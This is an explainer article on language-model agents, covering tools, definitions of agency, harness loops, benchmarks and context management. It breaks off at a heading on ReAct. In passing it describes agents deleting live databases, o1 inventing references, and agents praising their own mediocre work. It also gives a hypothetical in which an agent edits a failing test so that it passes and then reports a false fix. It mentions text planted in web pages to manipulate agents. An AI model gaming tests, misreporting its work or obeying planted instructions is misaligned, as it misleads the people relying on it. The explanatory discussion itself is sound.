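# Language models as agents: what tools add, why tools do not make an agent reliable, and how useful autonomy arrived between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

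## What can a language model not do by itself?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat programs built on language models. Since 2023 programmers have also used language models as agents, which call tools such as a web search or a command line repeatedly until they reach a goal. The first popular agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and most people had abandoned them by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). By early 2025, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were doing useful work with much the same kinds of tools.

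Looking first at a model without tools makes it easier to see what tools add. One example is a request familiar to most programmers: "find out why this program crashes and fix it".

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or white space (Raschka, *Next-token prediction*). Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Autoregressive text generation*, also by Raschka, shows one step of this loop. A full answer takes several hundred or several thousand steps.

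Predicting the next token can accomplish tasks other than finishing sentences, including small programming jobs. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example. If a model is given the line "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", the most likely continuation is a working function. Software does not always choose the most likely token, because doing so tends to produce formulaic text, so the same request can produce different answers.

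The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called the context window. The window has to hold the user's instructions, any pasted documents or code, the conversation so far, and the answer in progress. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a window of 200,000 tokens, or very roughly 150,000 English words, which is plenty for one crashing script but too little for the complete code of a large company's product. A bigger window is not necessarily better, because Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

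### Pretraining and post-training

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. CSET describes the cycle with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training software compares these with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers inside the network, to make "had" a little more probable. It then moves on to the next word. Because the text itself contains the right answers, nobody has to label anything by hand, and developers can repeat the cycle over enormous quantities of web pages, books and code. The parameters also come to hold a good deal of knowledge about the world, since information about history, for example, helps the network predict the next line of a history book.

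A model fresh from pretraining is an awkward assistant because it continues text, and the natural continuation of a request is not always a reply. CSET notes that if the user rephrases the line about Celsius as a polite instruction, such a model will probably not return anything useful. Given a request for help with a crashing program, it could just as well add a similar request from another user, since many programming forum pages continue that way. Part of the remedy is to arrange the text so that an answer is the natural continuation. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares this to a film script in which a person asks an AI assistant a question, but the assistant's reply is torn off. The model fills in the missing lines.

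The rest of the remedy is post-training, the second stage of training, which shapes how the model behaves. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer or, for mathematics and programming, from software that checks whether the answer is correct.

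GPT-4 got most of its knowledge from pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions and finds that the two versions did equally well on average. Post-training made GPT-4 better at following its users' intentions and improved its score on a test of common misconceptions. It also made the model's stated probabilities less accurate, though they had matched how often it was right quite closely before.

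A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so everyone who uses the model afterwards uses the same fixed numbers. Most of what a model lacks follows from this.

### What is missing

If the user types only the request about the crashing program, the model has no code to examine. The best it can do is ask for the code or list common reasons why programs crash. If the user then pastes in two hundred lines of code and the error message, the answer will be much better, and often correct. But it will still be a guess at the cause and a description of a repair, for several reasons.

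A language model by itself has no information about what happened after its training data ends. GPT-4's pretraining data mostly stops in September 2021, a year and a half before its release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists the same cutoff, April 2024, for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they were released four months apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cutoff is October 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. These dates matter in programming because programs depend on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain and keep changing. If a program crashes because a library changed after the cutoff, the model won't know about the change and will tend to suggest an older, more familiar cause.

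Language models tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with something plausible. The safety report for OpenAI's model o1 (OpenAI, 2024) found that o1 sometimes invented references when users asked for articles or books that it could not look up without internet access. In one case, o1 wrote in its reasoning that it should not make up references, then did so anyway. Invented references were rare, appearing in about 0.04% of roughly 100,000 test conversations. False answers were much more common on a set of 4,000 short factual questions, chosen partly to be hard, where o1 got 47% right and gave false answers to 44%.

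Private data is missing for a simpler reason. Developers train on public text and on collections they have licensed or built, and none of these is likely to contain the user's settings file, yesterday's server log, or the customer database that the program was reading when it stopped. Many crashes depend on such data. A program may handle a million rows correctly and fail on the one row where somebody typed a date into the price field. Unless the user finds that row and pastes it in, the model has only the code, which may look correct.

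A language model cannot guarantee an exact computation by itself. A computer that runs a loop ten thousand times gets the correct result every time. If a language model is asked what a variable will contain at the end of that loop, it generates likely digits, just as it generates likely words, and those digits may be wrong. GPT-4 answered only 92% of a standard set of grade-school word problems correctly, even though OpenAI had included some of the practice problems from that set in the pretraining data. Some of the errors may have come from misreading the question rather than from arithmetic.

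A model does better if it writes out its working first. *o1* is the clearest example. As *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) describes, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to break a problem into steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. But each step is still a prediction, so the result is more accurate but not exact. The remaining error can matter a lot in debugging, because a bug is usually a place where the code does something other than what it appears to do. Running the program would take a second and show what the code actually does, but a model without tools cannot run it.

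A language model also cannot remember past conversations by itself. OpenAI lists among GPT-4's limitations that it does not learn from experience. A chatbot seems to remember a long conversation because the software around the model supplies the whole conversation again at every turn. Developers can store the text more conveniently, but the model still needs it as input. A feature that Anthropic introduced in November 2026 keeps a conversation on its servers so that programmers need not resend it, and the stored copy expires five minutes after the last request, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. A user who comes back the next morning with the same crash therefore starts from nothing, unless some program has saved yesterday's diagnosis and puts it back into the context window. In 2025, Anthropic offered developers a separate tool that carries information between conversations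 by storing and retrieving notes, according to its *Release Notes*.

Finally, a language model only produces text, and that text changes nothing by itself. If the model writes a corrected version of a program, the faulty version stays on the user's disk until somebody copies the correction into the file. Somebody also has to run the program and, if it crashes again, paste the new error message into the chat. Many programmers have found this way of working worthwhile, but the model only gives advice, and the programmer has to carry it out and check the results.

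Tools can at least partly fill every one of these gaps. OpenAI also listed as a weakness that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and did not take care to double-check its work where a mistake was likely. Tools are less obviously a cure for this. A command line lets a model test its repair, but the model still has to choose to run the test and interpret the result.

### How benchmarks score such work

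Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a check, usually automatic, that determines whether each attempt passes. The success rate is the share of tasks the model passes.

A bare language model can take a test like HumanEval, which OpenAI used to test GPT-4, because each task fits in a short text and a single answer completes it. Each task describes a small Python function for the model to write. The test then runs the function on prepared inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. GPT-4 passed 67% of the tasks, against 48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

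The request about the crashing program calls for a different kind of test. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports an internal evaluation that comes close. The model received an open-source codebase, a plain-English description of a bug or missing feature, and the tools to make the change. It succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 38% for the company's previous best model. SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that appears in most comparisons of agents, is similar and uses real bug reports. Such benchmarks typically check the change with a set of small test programs. Those that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass.

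Success rates need careful interpretation. If test questions appear in the training data, the score partly measures recall. OpenAI found that portions of one well-known benchmark were in GPT-4's training set and left that benchmark out of its results. Tests can also miss problems, so a repair can pass them all and still be one that no maintainer would accept. Finally, a success rate is an average, so a score of 50% could come from a model that always solves the same half of the tasks or from one that solves each task on half of its attempts. Someone who wants to hand over a job without supervising it would much prefer the first model.

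### The models and their dates

Six releases matter for the period from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, the date of the report in Fortune (2023). It accepts text and images and returns text.
- GPT-4o followed on May 13, 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) presents it mainly as an advance in handling speech and images; on English text and code it matched GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, without surpassing it.
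- Claude 3.5 Sonnet became generally available on June 20, 2024, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* for that month. It was the company's mid-sized model, and it outperformed the larger Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of tests.
- o1 appeared first as a preview on September 12, 2024, with OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and in full on December 5. Users received its answers but not the full chain of thought that led to them.
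- An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived on October 22, 2024. Anthropic confusingly kept the old name. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) also announced an experimental ability to operate an ordinary computer by way of its screen, cursor and keyboard.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from February 24, 2025. It can answer at once or reason at length first, and the user chooses which, as Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* explains.

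All six models are old by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, launched on November 9 and intended for long stretches of work as an agent, has a context window five times as large as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

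## What makes a language model an agent?

Computer scientists called programs agents long before language models existed, but they never agreed on what the word meant. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, repeat Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. They thought the disagreement might be harmless, since people can build useful programs without settling a definition, but they worried that "agent" could become a "noise" term. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that something like this has happened, and gives the example of two papers from the same AI conference. The agents in one paper are language models linked together to make medical decisions, while the agents in the other learn to play hide and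 seek by trial and error.

Whether the programs people built on GPT-4 in 2023 were agents depends on the definition. They were agents if the term covers any language model that calls tools in a loop. But they mostly failed, so a definition that requires agents to be dependable excludes them.

### Definitions from before language models

The broadest definition comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person perceives with eyes and acts with hands. A program perceives by receiving keystrokes, files and network data, and it acts by writing files, sending data or displaying something on a screen, so a chatbot acts when it prints an answer.

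Russell and Norvig acknowledge that this definition is broad. They note that one could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4" after somebody types "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the idea of an agent as a way of analysing systems, not as a strict division between agents and non-agents.

Wooldridge and Jennings require more of an agent. Under their "weak notion" of agency, it works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A stronger notion, which they consider more contentious, also describes the agent in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. In a later textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge counts even a thermostat as an agent and requires initiative, responsiveness and social ability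 only of *intelligent* agents.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) sought a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They point out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition. They instead define an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it senses later. A designer can supply that agenda.

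Franklin and Graesser test their definition of an agent on a payroll program. The program reads data and produces payments, but it is not an agent, because the payments do not normally change what it reads next, and after one run it does nothing until somebody starts it again. A thermostat is an agent under their definition, because switching on the heating changes the temperature it measures next. They accept this odd result as a risk of defining the term at all.

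The condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later applies well to language models. If a model edits a crashing program and runs it again, any error message it gets depends on the edit.

### Definitions for language models

The confusion got worse with language models. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that people use "agent" for everything from a single prompt and response to customer support systems that work through many steps. Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter and had a language model sort them into 13 groups.

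Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) calls combinations of language models and tools "agentic systems" and divides them by who decides the order of the steps. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the possible paths in code, while in an agent, the model directs the process and chooses tools as it goes. Many builders have since adopted this distinction.

A company might handle customers' emails with a workflow that Anthropic calls routing. A model sorts each message, and ordinary code then sends refund requests to one prompt and technical questions to another. The model chooses the category, but it cannot add a step that the programmer left out. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. Diagnosing an unexplained crash is one such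 problem. Anthropic also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

The line between workflows and agents is not sharp. In one of Anthropic's five workflow patterns, a central model breaks a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. The programmer fixes this sequence of steps, but the model decides what the parts are. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) reports that some researchers therefore class the pattern as autonomous. Their test is whether a model or the programmer determines how many times the system calls a language model. Even so, Anthropic's wording has spread into research, and *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) adopts its definition of an agent.

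Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a shorter definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) The model outputs a request for a tool, the software around it, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it because in some systems one model sets the goal for another. He also left out memory because the conversation already holds the earlier steps and extra tools can store anything needed for longer.

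OpenAI has used several definitions. In press material for an event in October 2025, it described an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", which Willison (2025) criticised as vague. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives engineers a much more specific definition, in which an agent uses a language model to control how the work proceeds and to choose tools according to the state of the task. This definition excludes simple chatbots and models that answer once, and it is nearly the same as Anthropic's.

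Both companies define agents more loosely when they write for businesses. Anthropic's e-book *Building Effective AI Agents* suggests thinking of an agent as a "smart digital assistant", and OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes a system that plans, decides and acts independently within limits that people set.

Willison thought in September 2025 that people who build these systems had finally agreed on what "agent" means. Weber, writing a year later, finds that the terminology still varies, and adopts one of the broadest definitions, in which an agent is any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. Builders seem to agree more on design than on terminology. Weber also finds that the coding agents of four major providers use the same design, a loop of reasoning and tool calls that can pass parts of the job to other agents.

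### The ingredients

The narrower definitions draw on five ingredients, all present when an agent repairs a crashing program. The goal is a program that runs correctly. The tools might be a file editor and a command line. After each tool call, the model gets feedback, such as an error message or a test result, which Anthropic calls "ground truth" from the environment. The model chooses the next step, so if an unfamiliar file appears in the error message, it can open that file even though no programmer planned for this. The stopping condition may be the model's judgment that the work is finished or a maximum number of steps enforced by the harness.

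An agent needs feedback, control over its own steps, and a stopping condition. Without feedback, a model can write a ten-step plan and continue to step ten with no sign that step two failed. If the programmer chooses every step, the system is a workflow rather than an agent. Without a stopping condition, a model that has misunderstood the problem can keep making changes, and running up costs, until somebody notices.

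An agent therefore needs more than tools. Anthropic calls a model with tools, retrieval or memory an "augmented LLM", and treats it as a building block for both workflows and agents. Some people call the augmented LLM itself an agent, a usage that Willison says "never felt right" to him.

### Information tools and action tools

Agents use two kinds of tools. Information tools give the model information it lacks, such as today's news, the contents of a file or the result of a database query. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. This distinction is older than language models. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a 1994 description of the "softbot", a software robot that typed commands into a computer. Its sensors were commands such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, and its effectors were commands such as `mv`, which moves a file.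 OpenAI's guide similarly divides tools into data tools and action tools, and adds a third type for agents that serve as tools for other agents.

Action tools let a model's mistakes cause harm before anyone has a chance to notice them. A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but when an agent makes a wrong edit, the file has already changed, and the agent may build its next steps on the error. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but nobody can unsend an email, and a deleted database is gone unless there is a backup. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes them to the agents' having tools for irreversible actions. Without such tools, a model with the same faulty judgement could still have misled its users, but it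 could not have deleted anything.

OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool's risk by whether it can write data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The harness can then pause before a risky call and ask a person.

Action tools have become much more common. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All were built for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to language models. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, which Stein used as the measure of use, though some downloaded tools may never have run. Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some can make financial transactions.

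General-purpose tools blur the distinction, and Stein finds that they account for much of the growth. A command line can list files or delete them, and a browser can read a page or submit an order, so it makes more sense to classify each call than the whole tool. Information tools carry some risk too, because a web page can contain text planted to manipulate agents that read it. Planted instructions do more damage if the agent also has tools to carry them out.

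### Five cases

The table below compares the definitions by applying them to five systems: a thermostat, a chatbot that answers from memory, a chatbot that runs one web search before answering, a fixed pipeline that reads customers' emails and files a ticket for each, and a program in which a language model edits code and runs the tests until they pass. Apart from those for the thermostat, most of the entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

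| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot, from memory | Chatbot, one search | Ticket pipeline | Edits and tests code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Willison | No | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
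| OpenAI, press wording | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, engineers' guide | No | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Weber | No | Yes | Yes | Contains agents | Yes |

Everyone accepts a program that uses a language model to edit and test code as an agent. It has a goal and a clear stopping point, its edits change the test results it reads next, and the model decides what to try.

The thermostat has feedback and, loosely speaking, a goal, so it qualifies under several definitions not written for language models. It also fits OpenAI's press wording, because it works independently on behalf of the person who set the temperature. The ticket pipeline fits that wording too, because it can run all night without supervision. Neither is an agent under OpenAI's guide, because no language model controls the order of the work. The press wording doesn't specify whether "independently" means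 that nobody is watching or that nobody chose the steps in advance.

The chatbot with one search is the hardest case. Suppose the model asked for the search, read the results and decided it had enough information. If the harness would have let it search again, it was running in a loop that ended early, and Willison's definition arguably covers it. If the code permits only one search, there is no loop. Whether the chatbot is an agent therefore depends on how somebody set it up, which a user may not be able to tell from watching it do one easy task.

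Definitions also differ on whether an agent must change its environment. Bent requires an agent to make lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the environment's state. Suppose a research assistant reads fifty web pages, choosing each based on the last, and then answers a question. Anthropic and Willison would presumably call it an agent, but it fails Bent's first requirement unless its answer counts as a lasting change. Requiring tools that can change the environment would exclude many systems that otherwise work exactly like agents, so the broader definition seems preferable. But Bent is right that an agent that can only read is much less worrying to leave unattended.

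### Is agency a kind or a degree?

Cases like the single search have led some researchers to give up on a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI researchers use the word "agenticness" for how far a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as necessary, with little direct supervision. By this measure, a chatbot that runs one search has a little agenticness, and a program that repairs code has more. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher whom Bent quotes, similarly sees a "gray zone" between clear non-agents, such as a model prompted once, and clear agents, which plan, use tools and work through many steps. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls the OpenAI definition useful but defines "agentic AI" differently, as a software service that takes several steps within a company's business processes.

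Others have proposed scales of autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses one by Mirsky (2025) that runs from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). An L2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task on its own. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could send email, run commands and manage files, but they appeared to reach only L2 because they did not reliably recognise when they should defer to their owners.

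There is also a good argument for distinguishing agents from workflows. A programmer can often tell from the code whether the model or the program chooses the next step. This matters in practice because a reviewer can list every path a workflow might take, but no one can do this for an agent with a command line.

A single scale also combines properties that vary separately. Stein distinguishes an agent's autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its action space, which is the set of things it can do. Tools determine the action space. Autonomy depends on configuration, so the same coding agent can work through many steps unattended or ask permission along the way. The complexity of its goals depends on the underlying model, the context window and any memory system. A rise in "agenticness" could come from any of the three. If the tools stayed much the same between the agents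 of 2023 and those of early 2025, something other than tools must explain most of the improvement.

Bent combines the two views by setting minimum requirements for being an agent and then giving five dimensions along which agents differ. This seems the most sensible approach, even for someone who would choose different requirements.

### Agents as replacements for staff

Many business people use "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee, as in "sales agent" or "accounting agent". Willison likes this definition least. He argues that an AI agent, unlike an employee, can't take responsibility for a decision or learn from a mistake. He cites a 1979 IBM training slide for the rule that a computer must never make a management decision because it can't be held accountable.

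Franklin and Graesser had already traced the confusion to the word "agent", which can mean one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission. The technical definitions mostly develop the first meaning, while the talk of replacing staff relies on the second. The second meaning also raises the question of what the user has authorised the system to do, which is separate from capability because a system can have either one without the other.

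Willison also called agents of this kind "science fiction" in 2025. That judgement depends on what models can do, so it could go out of date quickly. His point about accountability is more durable, because a company that lets an agent issue refunds still has to answer for them, however well the agent performs.

### Does an agent have to be competent?

OpenAI's guide includes competence in its definition of an agent. An agent has characteristics that let it act "reliably and consistently" for a user, including the ability to recognise when the work is complete and to correct its own actions. Agenticness also includes competence, since it measures how far a system achieves its goals. Including competence is appealing because a customer who pays for an agent wants the job done, and a program that edits files for an hour without fixing anything is of no use to them.

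Russell and Norvig define an agent separately from a *rational* agent, which chooses the action it can expect to work best, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that moves back and forth between two squares. If each movement carries a penalty, a robot that keeps moving after both squares are clean is irrational, but it is still an agent. Wooldridge makes the related point that agents in all but the simplest environments have to be prepared for their actions to fail. A thermostat, for example, may switch on the heating and achieve nothing because somebody has left the door open.

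If the definition of an agent required competence, the same program would be an agent on easy tasks but not on hard ones, and people would have to measure its success rate before they knew what to call it. It would also be impossible to ask why some agents fail, because a program that failed wouldn't count as an agent. The software engineer Solomon Hykes defined an AI agent as "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop," a definition that doesn't require competence and that Willison (2025) quoted with approval.

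AutoGPT, one of the best-known programs of 2023, gave GPT-4 a goal and a set of tools and ran it in a loop. It often failed to finish what its users asked for. It was still an agent under the "tools in a loop" definition, so it can be compared directly with the better agents that followed.

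## How does an agent carry out a task, step by step?

AutoGPT had two parts, a language model and a harness that ran the model's tool calls, and later agents have the same two. The model cannot run code itself, so every tool call is a round trip, as Anthropic's developer documentation puts it, from the model to the harness and back.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a good example because its harness code is public. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works.

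### What the harness gives the model

Before the first step, the harness assembles a text for the model. In Codex, this text contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a statement of what the agent may do without asking, the location of its working folder, and finally the user's request. Each message in the text has a label showing how much weight the model should give it, and a developer's messages rank above a user's.

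A tool description consists of a name, an explanation of what the tool does, and a list of its inputs, as in Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)*. A tool for running commands might have this one:

```
name:         run_command
description:  Runs a command in the project folder and returns its output.
inputs:       command (text, required)
              timeout_seconds (whole number, optional)
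```

Because each input has a type, the harness can reject a call that puts a word where a number belongs.

Apart from its training, the model has only a tool's description to go on, so careless wording causes mistakes. Bolin gives the example of a weather tool whose name suggests a forecast, whose description mentions weather alerts for a US state, and whose inputs are a latitude and a longitude. A model would have to guess what the tool returns. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall instructions. After the model moved to a different folder, it kept making mistakes with file paths written relative to the current folder. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to require full paths.

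To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, usually in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```
{"name": "run_command", "input": {"command": "pytest"}}
```

Nothing happens on the computer until the harness reads the call and runs the command (`pytest` is a program that runs tests).

### The loop

The core of a harness fits in ten lines of pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + goal
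repeat at most 50 times:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(call) if allowed(call) else an error message
        add result to context
return "step limit reached"
```

On each pass, the model's only information about the task so far is the text in its context. If a file's contents are not there, the model has to read the file again or guess.

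Errors go into the context like any other result. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a desktop computer, a failed call returns a description of what went wrong, which the model can use to try something else. The guide also covers replies that contain several calls, such as clicking a search box, typing into it and taking a screenshot. The harness runs these in order and stops at the first failure, since typing is useless if the click missed the box. It then marks the remaining calls as not executed.

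The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool or when the harness reaches its limit on passes, which is ten by default in Anthropic's sample code. A reply without a tool call is the harness's only sign that the job is done, but that reply may be a question for the user rather than a report of success.

### One repair, call by call

Suppose a small online shop has a project with two files, `basket.py` and `tests/test_basket.py`. The first contains this function:

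```
def total(prices, discount):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal - discount
```

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to find out why a test is failing and fix it. The table shows a successful attempt, and the token counts are rough. The context starts at about 2,000 tokens, most of them instructions and tool descriptions.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Type | Context afterwards |
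|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | `basket.py`, `tests/test_basket.py` | Information | 2,100 tokens |
| 2 | Read `basket.py` | The three lines above | Information | 2,200 tokens |
| 3 | Run the tests | `test_ten_percent_off` failed: `total([20, 30], 10)` returned 40, but the test expects 45 | Information | 2,600 tokens |
| 4 | Change the last line of `basket.py` to `return subtotal * (100 - discount) / 100` | File saved | Action | 2,750 tokens |
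| 5 | Run the tests | 1 passed | Information | 2,850 tokens |

After step five, the model writes a short message to the user with no tool call in it, and the loop ends. Only step four changed the project. Running the tests counts as gathering information here because it doesn't change the files. If the tests wrote to the shop's live database, the same command would be an action.

The fix depends on how the model reads the result of step three. The name of the test shows that a discount of 10 means ten percent, and ten percent off 50 is 45. The function is wrong because it subtracts 10 instead. But a model that overlooked the name could reason that 50 minus 10 is 40 and conclude that the *test* is wrong. In step four it would change 45 to 40 in the test file. In step five the test would pass, and the agent would report that it had fixed the problem. Both steps follow logically from the misreading,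 but the test would no longer reveal the mistake, and the shop would keep charging customers the wrong amount.

The loop can correct other misreadings, but only if the mistake shows up in the feedback. If the model understood that the discount was a proportion but wrote `subtotal * (1 - discount)`, step five would return −450 and another failure, and the model could try again.

The context grew by less than half in this example, but the model read it six times, once for each tool call and once for the final message, so it processed about 14,500 input tokens in all. If the context starts with *p* tokens and each step adds *k*, the model processes *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens over *n* calls. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more at each step, it processes nearly 1.5 million over fifty calls, although the context never exceeds 55,000.

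Companies avoid most of this work by caching, or storing the calculations for text that the model has already processed. Bolin explains that a cache works only if the new input begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Codex therefore adds to the end of the context and avoids editing what is already there. For instance, if the user changes the agent's permissions during a task, Codex adds a message about the change and leaves the original permissions message alone.

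### What the harness decides and what the model decides

The model decides which tools to call, with what inputs and in what order, and when to stop. The harness determines which tools exist, whether each call runs, how long it may take, and what text the model receives. For example, the developer could have prevented the bad repair above by having the harness block edits to test files.

Codex sends the model a message stating which folders it may write to, whether it has network access and when to ask the user for approval. Codex also runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that enforces limits on files and the network. The message helps the model avoid trying commands that would be blocked, but the sandbox is the safeguard, because a model can ignore or misread the message. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their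 own limits.

If a person has to approve risky calls, Anthropic advises developers to ask for confirmation before each call rather than once per reply, because one reply can contain every step of a consequential action, such as filling in a form and submitting it.

A test that never finishes would stall the loop, so Codex's command tool accepts a time limit as an input. Developers can also cap the number of tokens in each reply.

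A harness can take over part of the decision about when the work is finished. In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a harness that uses three agents to build whole applications. One agent writes a plan, another builds the application, and a third tests it by clicking through it in a browser. If the application falls short on any of several criteria, the builder gets the tester's criticisms and tries again. The engineer added the tester because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre.

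The engineer compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked right at first, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. The three-agent harness produced a playable version, though it cost more than twenty times as much. Early versions of the separate tester found real faults but approved the work anyway, and the engineer had to revise its instructions several times. This was one engineer's comparison on a single request, so it shows that such a harness *can* help, but not how often.

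### When the context fills up

A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results may not fit in the context window. If they don't, the harness has to remove something. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version. At first, the user had to enter a command, and the model then wrote a summary that became the new starting text. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically when the context passes a set length.

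Compaction can lose details that matter later. In the repair above, a summary might record that the test expects 45 and gets 40 but omit the test's name, which was the only evidence that the discount was a percentage.

Another approach is a context reset, in which the harness clears the context and starts a new agent that reads a handover note about the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic's engineer used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of what the company calls "context anxiety": the model began to wrap up the work too early as it approached what it treated as the end of its context window. Compaction did not solve this, since the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Resets solved it, but they made the harness slower and more complicated, and the note had to contain everything the new agent needed.

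The next model the engineer used, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly did not have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. The harness had also divided the building work into short stages. The engineer removed these when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and the builder then worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer concludes that each part of a harness is based on an assumption that the model needs help with something, and that these assumptions can quickly go out of date.

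### Where the parts came from

The main parts of this design appeared between 2021 and 2024, and the loop itself is older than GPT-4.

#### WebGPT (December 2021)

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could issue about ten commands, including ones to search, follow a link, scroll, save a quotation and finish. The harness ran each command and showed the model the result until the model finished or reached a limit of 100 actions in the main tests. The harness ignored any output that wasn't a valid command but still counted it towards the limit.

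Unlike most later agents, WebGPT started each step with a new context, which contained the question, the current page and a summary of what it had done so far. It had no other memory of earlier steps.

With pretraining alone, the model could not have used the browser, because it had not learned the format of the commands. OpenAI collected about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained the model to imitate them. The best system also generated 64 answers to each question and used a second model to choose the one people would probably like most. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

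All of WebGPT's tools were for gathering information. It could send searches to Bing and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues cited this limit as one reason they thought the risks were very low. They noted that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer.

#### ReAct (October 2022)

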